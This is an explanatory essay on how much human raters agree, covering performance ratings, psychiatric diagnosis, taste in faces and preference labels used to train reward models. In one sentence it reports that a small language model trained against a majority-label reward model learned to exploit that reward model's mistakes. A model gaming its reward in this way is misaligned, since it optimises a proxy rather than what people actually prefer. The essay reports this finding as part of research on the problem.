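Complaints about performance ratings go back at least to 1920, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote that raters could not judge a person's qualities independently of one another. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) provides the best-known estimate of their reliability. Across 40 studies, two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance correlated at 0.52 on average. Supervisors agreed with each other more than employees' peers did, and raters always agreed with themselves more than with anyone else.

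Personnel researchers use the 0.52 figure to correct other results. Suppose a hiring test correlates at 0.30 with supervisors' ratings. To estimate how well the test would predict ratings free of error, they divide 0.30 by the square root of the reliability, 0.52, and get 0.42. With a reliability of 0.65, they would get only 0.37, so the choice of reliability estimate affects how good the test looks.

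*An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings* (2024), the most recent large meta-analysis, found an average reliability of 0.65. It covers 132 samples and uses a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating the average. Most of the employees behind the 1996 figure came from one large study, and they were supervisors. That may explain part of the difference, because the update found lower agreement about managers (0.57) than about other staff (0.68). It recommends that researchers stop using a single average for all jobs.

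In *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000), Murphy and DeShon argue that correlations between supervisors' ratings don't measure reliability, because supervisors differ systematically and such differences are not random error. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues describe an employee whom one supervisor mostly sees with clients and another mostly sees managing logistics. If the employee is good at one and poor at the other, the two ratings should differ, and both may be accurate.

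Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that this argument confuses reliability with validity, which they treat as separate. They added that the standard models become unusable for much of psychology if researchers cannot treat differences between raters as measurement error. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that the field had moved beyond that strict separation, and that a model of measurement should reflect how people actually produce their ratings.

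Both sides accept that supervisors disagree, but they dispute how much of the disagreement counts as error. That depends on the purpose of the rating. All of it is error when the goal is to predict what another supervisor would say, but when the goal is to describe the employee's work as a whole, each supervisor's rating may contribute part of the description.

Jackson and colleagues tried to measure the components in two samples of 392 and 342 employees. Differences linked to the rater explained more than 49% of the variation in ratings, and an employee's general standing explained more than 27%. Particular qualities such as teamwork explained between 1% and 11%, which fits Thorndike's complaint. Estimated reliability rose considerably if even a moderate part of the rater-related variation was informative. But they could not tell from their data how large that part was, so they borrowed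 an approximate value from research on assessment centres, where trained observers rate job candidates in standard exercises.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association tested agreement between clinicians before it published DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. The trials enrolled 2,246 patients and involved 279 clinicians at 11 sites (Clarke et al., 2013, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*). More than 86% of the patients had two interviews with different clinicians, four hours to two weeks apart. The clinicians did not know any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed patients in their usual way and then completed a computerized symptom checklist.

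*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports kappas for the 23 diagnoses with enough patients. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, a category that includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. It was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. For a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, it was about zero in adults.

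A more concrete measure is how often the second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis. If each clinician gives a diagnosis to a share p of patients, the chance of confirmation is p + κ(1 − p). At the Houston site, PTSD had 42% prevalence and a kappa of 0.69, so the second clinician would confirm 82% of diagnoses. Depression had 36% prevalence and a kappa of 0.25, so the second clinician would confirm only 52%.

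*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the trials, illustrates a kappa of 0.46 with two colleagues who agree 85% of the time about an illness that affects 10% of patients. The arithmetic is wrong if 85% is the overall agreement rate. The two would agree on 82% of patients by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. A kappa of 0.46 requires agreement on about 90% of patients, and even then the second clinician would confirm only about half of the first one's diagnoses.

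The low figure for depression has several causes. According to the editorial, the criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. Many patients also meet the criteria for more than one disorder. One clinician may record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They then agree about PTSD but disagree about the other diagnoses, even if both noticed the same symptoms.

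The two clinicians also spoke with the patient separately, and the patient may have told them different things. Trials for the previous edition used carefully selected patients and structured interviews, and often had two clinicians watch the same recording. The criteria for depression had not changed since then, so stricter testing probably accounts for much of the apparent decline in reliability. People who compare two texts also see the same material, so their disagreements do not come from having seen different evidence.

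Agreement also varied by site. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Reliability therefore depends on which clinicians see which patients, as well as on the diagnosis.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgments into three components (summarised in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*). Level noise is variation in raters' average judgments, as when one judge passes longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is variation in how raters respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

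Suppose two raters score two texts out of ten, and score them again the next day.

| | Text X, day 1 | Text X, day 2 | Text Y, day 1 | Text Y, day 2 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The overall average is 5.5, and the raters' averages are 2 points above and below it, so level noise, measured as a squared distance, is 4. Text X averages 6, so we would expect Rater 1, who is 2 points more generous than average, to give it 8. Rater 1 gives it 9 on average, and every other combination of rater and text is also off by one point, so pattern noise is 1. Each score is one point away from the same rater's two-day average for that text, so occasion noise is also 1. The three add up to 6, which is the average squared distance between the scores and the average for their text.

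A pairwise comparison removes level noise. Rater 1's generosity raises both texts' scores equally, so it doesn't affect which one Rater 1 prefers. If Rater 1 had scored only Y and Rater 2 only X, Y would have won 6 to 3, although X has the higher average. Comparison also cancels the effect of a mood that lowers every score on a given day, provided the rater judges both texts in one sitting.

Pattern noise and the rest of occasion noise remain. Rater 1 prefers X on both days, but Rater 2 prefers Y on the first day and X on the second. A form of level noise can also return if the task includes ties or degrees of preference, because some people are more willing than others to call two answers equal or one "much better".

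In the book's best-known case, about 50 underwriters at an insurance company each priced the same risks. Kahneman describes the audit in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The researchers picked two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their prices by the average of those prices. Executives expected a difference of about 10%, but the audit found 50%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* mentions quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by 55% of their average. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the disparity in criminal sentencing was about as large. The average sentence in one study was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

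The 50% figure alone does not support Kahneman's conclusion that the underwriters were wasting their time. If the risks range in value from $1,000 to $100,000, prices that differ by half still separate cheap risks from expensive ones. The figure also does not distinguish level noise from pattern noise. If the underwriter who quoted $16,700 charges 76% more than the other on every policy, the two would always agree about which of two policies should cost more. The audit shows that customers pay very different prices depending on who handles their case, but it does not measure how well the underwriters would compare policies.

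### Why averaging raises reliability

Averaging several raters' scores reduces all three kinds of noise. Let S be the variance that comes from real differences between items and E the variance that comes from a single rater's noise. The reliability of one rater is r = S / (S + E). If k raters work independently, the noise in their average has a variance of only E/k, while S stays the same. The reliability of the average is therefore S / (S + E/k), which we can rewrite as

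Rₖ = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r].

The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, estimates the reliability of an average of several ratings. For peer review, with r = 0.34, the average of two reviewers has a reliability of 2 × 0.34 / 1.34 = 0.51. A third reviewer raises it to 0.61, and it takes eight to reach 0.80. Each added reviewer helps less because there is less noise left to remove.

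| Judgment | One judge | Average of three | Judges needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts, main estimate | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |
| Manuscripts, large studies weighted more | 0.23 | 0.47 | 14 |
| Job performance, 1996 estimate | 0.52 | 0.76 | 4 |
| Job performance, 2024 estimate | 0.65 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Diagnosis of PTSD | 0.67 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Diagnosis of major depression | 0.28 | 0.54 | 11 |

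The formula can also estimate a single rater's reliability from the reliability of an average. The grant readers' 0.88 was for ratings averaged over 4.3 people, which implies 0.63 for one reader. That is still much higher than the 0.34 for a single journal reviewer, so averaging explains only part of the difference.

Averaging ratings works only if the raters' errors are independent, since a mistake that everyone makes remains in the average. Even then, the average describes the group, and may be of little use to someone who wants to know what a particular person would prefer.

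### Shared and private taste

The second condition matters most for judgments of beauty. Researchers have long known that people agree about faces, and papers often report the agreement as a Cronbach's alpha above 0.9. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) explains why this is misleading. Cronbach's alpha, unlike Krippendorff's, measures the reliability of the raters' average, so it rises with the number of raters even if they agree no better.

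Individual raters agree with each other much less than group averages do. Williams and Garrido (2025) put the typical correlation between two people's ratings of the same faces at 0.3 to 0.4. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 35 raters whose scores correlate at 0.35 would produce an alpha of 0.95. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, which used photographs, the average ratings of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of two individual participants correlated at only 0.40 on average.

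In a 2006 study, the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp had people rate the attractiveness of faces twice, to separate lasting differences in taste from erratic answers. Williams and Garrido report that the same person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.7, roughly double the correlation between people. Hönekopp divided the stable part of the ratings into shared taste, which raters have in common, and private taste, which is particular to each rater. His "beholder index" is the private share of that stable part.

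Dividing agreement between people by self-agreement gives a rough estimate of the shared portion, as it does for repeated comparisons of model outputs. Here it is about 0.35 / 0.7, or one half, and Hönekopp's fuller analysis found the same. In the terms of *Noise*, private taste is the stable part of pattern noise, which is a type of error, though few people would consider their own taste in faces an error.

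Even the average of an unlimited number of raters would correlate at only √0.35 = 0.59 with one person's ratings, while a model that had perfectly learned that person's stable taste could reach √0.7 = 0.84.

Medical News Today reported a similar finding from an online test with more than 35,000 participants, saying that people agree about 50% on which faces are beautiful. If the figure refers to a share of variation, as Hönekopp's does, it does not mean that two people pick the same face half the time, as they would by guessing.

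Kramer and colleagues extended the method to other judgments. They had 60 students rate 200 photographs, with ten students rating each of six traits twice. Shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgments of trustworthiness and dominance, as they had for attractiveness. Whether the students already knew the faces made no apparent difference.

People seem to agree relatively well in their taste in faces. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* applied Hönekopp's method to faces and abstract artworks and found a much larger share of private taste for the art. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found that taste in voices varies greatly from person to person, whichever measure of agreement it used. The exact shares are uncertain. The art study and another on artworks, *Warm, lively, rough*, give no margins of error for them, on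 the grounds that the usual standard errors are inadequate for such estimates.

The consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, treats a work as creative to the extent that judges agree it is. People familiar with a field independently rate a set of collages, poems or other works. They receive no criteria and compare the works with one another instead of with an outside standard. Researchers usually report the reliability of the whole panel, so their figures need the same conversion as those for faces. If ten judges reach an alpha of 0.80, the reliability of one judge is only 0.29. The panel can therefore rank the works fairly consistently even though one judge's ratings would be a poor substitute for the panel's.

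The shared portion of taste can vary even within one kind of material. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found that people mostly agree on directly visible qualities such as masculinity, while judgments of trustworthiness depend mostly on individual differences. Using a more varied set of faces increased the shared portion. An earlier version, released in 2023, also found more shared variation when people answered yes or no than when they used a scale with several points.

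## How much information does a given agreement rate contain?

If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, each of them may be right more than 73% of the time, and a reward model may be able to predict more than 73% of their choices. How much more depends on why they disagree. Researchers can't observe the reasons directly, so they assume a model of how raters choose. Three simple models lead to different interpretations of the same agreement rate, and an experiment with majority votes gives some evidence about which is closest to the truth.

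### A model in which every pair has a right answer

Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that every rater picks it with the same probability p, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate a is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p + 2p².

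Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, 1 − p, because raters who are wrong 84% of the time agree as often as raters who are right 84% of the time. The formula above applies if raters do better than chance.

At 73% agreement, each rater is right about 84% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, two such raters are both right on about 70, both wrong on about 3, and divided on 27. When they agree, they are right 96% of the time.

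The usual unit for how much a label teaches is the bit, the amount learned from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A rater who is always right supplies one bit per pair, and a rater who tosses a coin supplies none. In between,

information per label = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains once the rater has answered.

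| Agreement rate | Accuracy of each rater | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 0.04 bit |
| 56% (persuasive arguments) | 67% | 0.09 bit |
| 63% | 75% | 0.20 bit |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bit |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 bit |
| 84% (selected legal answers) | 91% | 0.57 bit |

Under this model, raters who agree 53% of the time are right 62% of the time, even though their agreement rate is close to what guessing would produce. Their labels still carry little information. About 830 of them would supply as much as 100 labels from raters who agree 73% of the time. If several raters voted on each pair, about 15 of the weaker raters would match the accuracy of one stronger rater.

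For balanced choices between two options, 2a − 1 is Cohen's kappa, so 2p − 1 is the square root of kappa. When agreement is low, the information per label is about 0.72 times kappa, so doubling a low kappa roughly doubles the information per label.

Raters need not be equally accurate. One who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 76% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs, and their average accuracy is 85%, slightly higher than that of two equally accurate raters with the same agreement rate.

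*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) replaces independence with a weaker assumption, that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. If two raters are each right with probability p, both are then right with probability at least p². They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate a is at least p², and their accuracy is at most √a. For 73% agreement, that limit is about 85%. Actual accuracy may be lower, because raters can agree on a wrong answer.

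### The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy

Many comparisons, such as the one between the two goldfish poems, may have no right answer. A second model does not assume that one exists. In this model, m is the share of the whole rater pool that would choose the more popular answer for a given pair. Two raters picked at random then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)².

A reward model that doesn't know which rater it has to match can do no better than predict the popular answer every time, which is correct with probability m. Since 1 − m is never larger than m,

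m² + (1 − m)² ≤ m² + (1 − m)·m = m.

The best possible prediction is thus at least as accurate as the agreement rate on every pair, and so on average as well. There is also an upper limit. On a single pair, m equals (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, by the same algebra as before. The square-root curve flattens as a rises, so if some pairs are more contested than others, the average of m falls below what the formula gives for the average agreement rate. Together,

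a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

At 73% agreement, the maximum accuracy in predicting a single rater's choice is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. It is 84% if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair of responses, and 73% if they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, where no prediction can be right more than half the time. A good reward model can exceed the agreement rate because it always predicts the majority choice, while individual raters sometimes choose the minority one.

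A classifier can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree, but many researchers have treated that rate as a limit. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same claim in well-cited papers, university lectures and the slides of textbook authors, although an earlier survey had listed 20 systems that exceeded the agreement rate. SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings, was created partly because models had reached the agreement rate on older sets, which its creators took to mean that those sets could no longer measure progress.

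Richie and colleagues tested the claim by simulation. Two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes at random, with odds that depended on a single property of the item. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of these labels and compared it with both annotators on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. For balanced classes, these values correspond to agreement rates of 58% and about 67%. The formula gives a ceiling between 58% and 70% when annotators agree 58% of the time, so the model came close to the upper limit.

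The advantage persisted when the annotators used different thresholds or answered more consistently. It disappeared when they relied heavily on a property missing from the trained model's input. Model performance also tended to be low when agreement was low, which may be why people treat agreement as a ceiling on performance.

In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on. It matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, which they described as nearly equal to the 66.9% agreement between raters. But given the limits above, the ceiling at 66.9% agreement could be anywhere from 67% to 79%, so the reward model may have been anywhere from almost at the ceiling to about 12 points below it.

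The ceiling also depends on what the reward model has to predict. If the target is the majority choice of a very large group, the ceiling is 100% wherever the group isn't evenly split. If the reward model is given the rater's identity, it can learn that person's tastes, and self-agreement replaces agreement between people in the formula. For a rater who repeats 80% of their earlier choices, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%.

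Estimating m directly from a few votes per item tends to overstate it. If the population is evenly divided on a set of pairs and three raters judge each pair, about a quarter of the pairs will get unanimous votes and the rest will split two to one, so the winning side will have 75% of the votes on average. A researcher who used these observed shares as the estimate would put the ceiling at 75%, when it is 50%.

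*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimated how much error no classifier could avoid on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labeled with emotions by an average of 3.4 people each. With seven categories, the estimates ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. Estimates of the share of one classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, though a share above 100% is impossible. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of that classifier's error was unavoidable.

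### A model with normally distributed quality and error

The two models above start from choices, but psychologists mostly report the reliability of scores. A third model connects choices to score reliability. It assumes that text quality and each rater's independent error are normally distributed, with variances S and E respectively. One rater's reliability is then ρ = S / (S + E), as in the averaging formula.

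Two raters compare the same two texts, and each chooses the one that seems better. The gap each rater perceives is the true gap plus the difference between that rater's errors on the two texts. Its variance is 2S + 2E. The raters share the 2S that comes from the true gap, so their perceived gaps have correlation ρ. They agree when both gaps have the same sign.

Geometry gives the probability. Draw two arrows from one point, one for each rater, separated by an angle θ whose cosine is ρ. A pair of texts is a third arrow in a random direction, and each rater prefers the first text if the third arrow lies within 90° of that rater's own. The raters disagree for a share θ/π of all directions, so

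a = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The table uses this formula in both directions. Values marked ≈ come from the formula and the others from the studies.

| Judgment | Reliability of one rater | Agreement on two-way choices |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | ≈ 0.19 | 56% |
| Manuscripts, large studies weighted more | 0.23 | ≈ 57% |
| MultiPref | 0.27 | ≈ 59% |
| Manuscripts, main estimate | 0.34 | ≈ 61% |
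| Attractiveness of faces | 0.35 | ≈ 61% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.39 | ≈ 63% |
| Job performance, 1996 estimate | 0.52 | ≈ 67% |
| Reddit summaries, training data | ≈ 0.64 | 72% |
| Job performance, 2024 estimate | 0.65 | ≈ 73% |
| Requests from OpenAI's customers | ≈ 0.65 | 72.6% |
| Selected legal answers | ≈ 0.87 | 83.9% |

An agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.66, well above its kappa of 0.46, because a choice records which text seemed better but not by how much. Comparing that kappa with the reliabilities psychologists report therefore understates how well OpenAI's raters agreed. On a common scale, they agreed about as well as supervisors do in the 2024 estimate, and clearly better than peer reviewers.

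The agreement estimates for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 fall instead. Both report quadratic weighted kappas, which behave like reliabilities, so the normal model puts agreement at 59% for MultiPref and 63% for HelpSteer2. Treating the figures as ordinary kappas would give 63% and 69%.

All these conversions assume pairs drawn at random from one population of texts, so the 0.87 for the selected legal answers is too high for legal answers in general.

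### A test with three raters

Data from Stiennon and colleagues can help decide between the models. Raters in their summarization project agreed with one another 72% of the time, and a single rater agreed with a researcher equally often. On comparisons that enough raters had judged, the majority choice of three raters agreed with a researcher 77% of the time.

The right-answer model predicts a slightly larger rise. At 72% agreement, each rater is right with probability p = 0.83, and the majority of three raters is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, or 92%. If the researcher is also right 83% of the time, the majority and the researcher agree on 78% of comparisons (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17).

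The same 72% agreement can arise under the model in Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), where raters all agree on easy items and each toss a coin on hard ones. With balanced categories, kappa then estimates the share of easy items. If 44% of pairs are easy, raters agree on all of those and on half of the remaining 56%, which gives 44% + 28% = 72%. A majority vote wouldn't raise agreement with the researcher above 72%, because raters are already unanimous on the easy pairs and the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss.

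The normal model falls in between, at about 75%, because it includes pairs of every difficulty. The table also shows the reward-model ceiling under each assumption.

| Assumption, given 72% agreement | Majority of three agrees with a researcher | Ceiling on predicting one choice |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally hard, with a right answer | 78% | 83% |
| Quality and error normally distributed | 75% | 79% |
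| 44% of pairs obvious, the rest coin tosses | 72% | 72% |
| Observed | 77% | at least 77% |

The last entry does not depend on a model. Asking three raters predicts a researcher's choice correctly 77% of the time on these comparisons, so 72% cannot be the limit on accuracy.

The result counts against the pure coin-toss assumption. On at least some of the pairs that divided raters, more of them leaned one way than the other, and voting recovered that leaning. The result doesn't distinguish between the other two assumptions. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77%, but similar rates in their paper have standard errors of 2 or 3 points, and an error of that size would cover both 75% and 78%.

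The rise also doesn't show that the majority was right. The researchers had trained the raters to judge as they did, so a vote may only have matched the researchers' standards more reliably. A population with firm but different tastes would also produce a rise. If 83% of people always prefer the first summary and 17% always prefer the second, most people in a random group of three will usually prefer the first. The numbers would be the same if everyone were looking for a right answer and missed it 17% of the time.

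The difference between the worlds matters when cleaning a dataset by keeping only the pairs on which two raters agree. In the right-answer world, about 4% of the remaining labels are wrong, while in the coin-toss world, 39% of the remaining pairs are coin tosses that happened to match. Requiring more raters to agree greatly reduces chance matches, since five coins all match only once in 16 tries on average. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if five people are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, no more than 5% of those are likely to be chance matches. Kappa for the whole set would still be about 0.64, which is below a common threshold for accepting data.

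Reward models may not need such cleaning. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones but were still worth including. Excluding the raters who agreed least did not help either. This fits the calculation of information per label, in which even a weak label carries some information as long as the rater does better than chance.

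The right-answer model also supports the project's decision to collect only one label for most comparisons. At 72% agreement, three labels on three different pairs provide 1.04 bits in total, while three labels on the same pair provide 0.69 bits, because the second and third partly repeat the first.

### What a split vote leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when raters vote anonymously and must choose one of two answers, even an unlimited number of votes on a pair can't show why they disagree. An even split could come from raters who all choose at random, from two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from raters who see no difference and would have declined to choose if they could. All three cases produce the same data but call for different responses. A developer might average out the noise in the first, fit the model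 to individual users in the second, and ask a more specific question in the third.

The proof also identifies what extra data would settle the matter. Self-agreement gives one piece. Let τ be the variance between raters in their leaning on a pair, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as in the self-agreement calculation. Then

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = τ/2.

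If people disagree with each other on 28% of comparisons and with their own earlier choices on 20%, the gap is 8 points and average τ is 0.16. Both would be zero if everyone had the same leaning on each pair. An option to abstain shows what share of raters have no preference. Distinguishing between different leanings, a shared leaning and no preference requires both repeated comparisons and an option to abstain.

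Saravanan and colleagues have so far tested this only on artificial data built to match the theory. Each comparison had 512 ordinary votes, between 2 and 64 repeated judgments, and an equal number of votes that allowed abstention. Preference datasets typically have one to five votes per comparison, so repeated judgments and abstentions are more likely to show how common each kind of disagreement is across a dataset than to explain a particular split vote.

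### Training on the spread of votes

Developers who have several votes per pair can record either the winner alone or the share of votes each answer received. The Bradley–Terry penalty works with either. With shares, if three of four raters prefer an answer, the penalty includes three-quarters of a choice in its favour and one-quarter against.

The statistical argument favours shares. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training language models to report how a population would judge an answer, proves that the average of several raters' votes is an unbiased estimate of the population's preference, with variance inversely proportional to the number of raters. With four raters and an evenly divided population, the standard error is still 25 percentage points. But these errors cancel over many similar pairs, so a reward model can learn shares even from data with one label per pair.

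Majority labels exaggerate how strongly people prefer the more popular answer, and this bias does not cancel. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a majority of three will choose it 78% of the time, and a very large panel will almost always choose it. A reward model trained on these three-person majority labels would become too confident, giving that answer a lead of 1.3 points when the population's preferences justify only 0.85.

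Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two kinds of label on four datasets with split votes. Three contain human judgments, while in the fourth, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models. They dropped tied pairs. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model on two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probability and what the person chose. Lower is better, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

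| Training data, benchmark | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier score, vote shares | Brier score, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Training on vote shares gave better accuracy and better probabilities than training on majority labels in three of the four comparisons. In the other, majority labels did better, by a wider margin than any of the accuracy gains from shares. The clearest effect is on confidence. On PPE-P, both reward models trained on majority labels had worse Brier scores than a model that always answered 50%. So did the HelpSteer3 model trained on shares, which suggests that recording the spread of votes reduces overconfidence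 but doesn't eliminate it.

Fang and colleagues then used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. With the reward model trained on majority labels, the language model soon began to get worse as it learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Another reward model scored the results, so the test doesn't show what people would have preferred.

A vote of 55 to 45 may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one of them delights some people and annoys others. A Bradley–Terry model gives the answers similar scores in both cases. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer an average score and a standard deviation, so it can mark an answer as divisive. But comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every average and standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

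As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose rating individual answers as well, on a coarse scale such as bad, normal and good. The chances that an answer passes the scale's two thresholds give two equations for the answer's two unknown numbers. Adding such ratings to the MultiPref data raised accuracy on RewardBench to as much as 82.1%, compared with 73.2% for a Gaussian model without them. On PPE-P, the version that used ratings from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% from vote shares alone. The extra ratings in these experiments came from language models and a separate reward model rather than people, so part of the improvement may come from those models' judgment and not from better use of human disagreement.

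## How does agreement change when the comparison gets harder?

Raters agree less when the two answers are closer in quality. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs and about 65% on the hardest. A comparison can also be hard because one answer has a flaw that takes work to find, such as a wrong step deep in a calculation. Agreement may then fall or rise, and the rate alone doesn't show whether raters found the flaw. Agreement also varies with the type of task and whether people compare answers or score them one at a time, although these effects are often smaller than published figures suggest.

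### When the answers are close in quality

In the easiest pairs that Stiennon and colleagues describe, a model trained only on demonstrations wrote one summary and the post's author wrote the other. In the hardest pairs, a single model trained by reinforcement learning wrote both summaries, so they probably shared many strengths and faults. The researchers judged both sets themselves by the same criteria, so the 15-point difference in agreement most likely comes from the pairs, not the raters.

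Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part, two people agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when they counted. Zheng and colleagues then sorted the pairs of models by the difference in their win rates. Agreement between people and GPT-4 acting as a judge rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most uneven ones. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the same pattern among human raters. Three people judged each comparison, and their reliability was lower when the two models had similar win rates than when one clearly won.

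Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody read the answers closely. Suppose one model usually writes better than another, and two judges who recognise its style each vote for it 95% of the time, whatever the question. They will agree on 90.5% of comparisons. High agreement on uneven match-ups therefore shows that raters can tell which model is better, but not that they can rank two answers from the same model. A reward model has to rank answers from the same model during reinforcement learning, so the 65% is a better guide than the 80% to the human signal available for that task.

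### What happens when the spread of quality halves

The normal model makes it possible to calculate how much agreement falls when answers become more alike. Start from 73% agreement, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.66. If the variance of a rater's error is E = 1, then the variance of true quality is

S = 0.66 / 0.34 = 1.94.

Now halve the spread of true quality, measured as a standard deviation, and leave the raters as they were. The variance falls to a quarter, so S = 0.485. Reliability becomes 0.485 / 1.485 = 0.33, and agreement becomes

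½ + arcsin(0.33)/π = 61%.

| Spread of true quality | Reliability of one rater | Agreement rate | Chance that a rater picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.89 | 85% | 89% |
| Starting point | 0.66 | 73% | 80% |
| Halved | 0.33 | 61% | 69% |
| Quartered | 0.11 | 53% | 61% |

The raters are equally careful in all four rows. They make more mistakes in the lower rows because the same error is larger than many of the differences they have to detect. Each mistake also matters less, since the answer they wrongly choose is not much worse. After the spread halves, averaging four raters' scores restores the reliability that one rater's score had before, and after it halves again, it takes sixteen raters.

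Psychologists call this effect restriction of range. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024), which describes a teaching tool for such problems, illustrates it with grant applications. If researchers calculate reliability only for proposals of similar quality, they will often get an estimate of zero, even when the same reviewers are reliable enough across all the proposals. A low agreement rate thus reflects both the raters and the set of items.

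### Does agreement fall as models improve?

If all the leading models answer a routine question well, the differences between their answers will be small, and annotators should agree less. But models don't necessarily become closer in quality as they improve. A new model may be much better than its predecessor, and users may ask harder questions, on which the models again differ widely.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the clearest recent case of low agreement on strong models. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by GPT-5 and one by GPT-4o, or one by DeepSeek-R1 and one by DeepSeek-V3. The readers chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities, such as authenticity and empathy, and could not call a tie. Two readers chose the same overall favourite 51.9% of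 the time and agreed 53.9% of the time on average across all six questions, barely more than chance.

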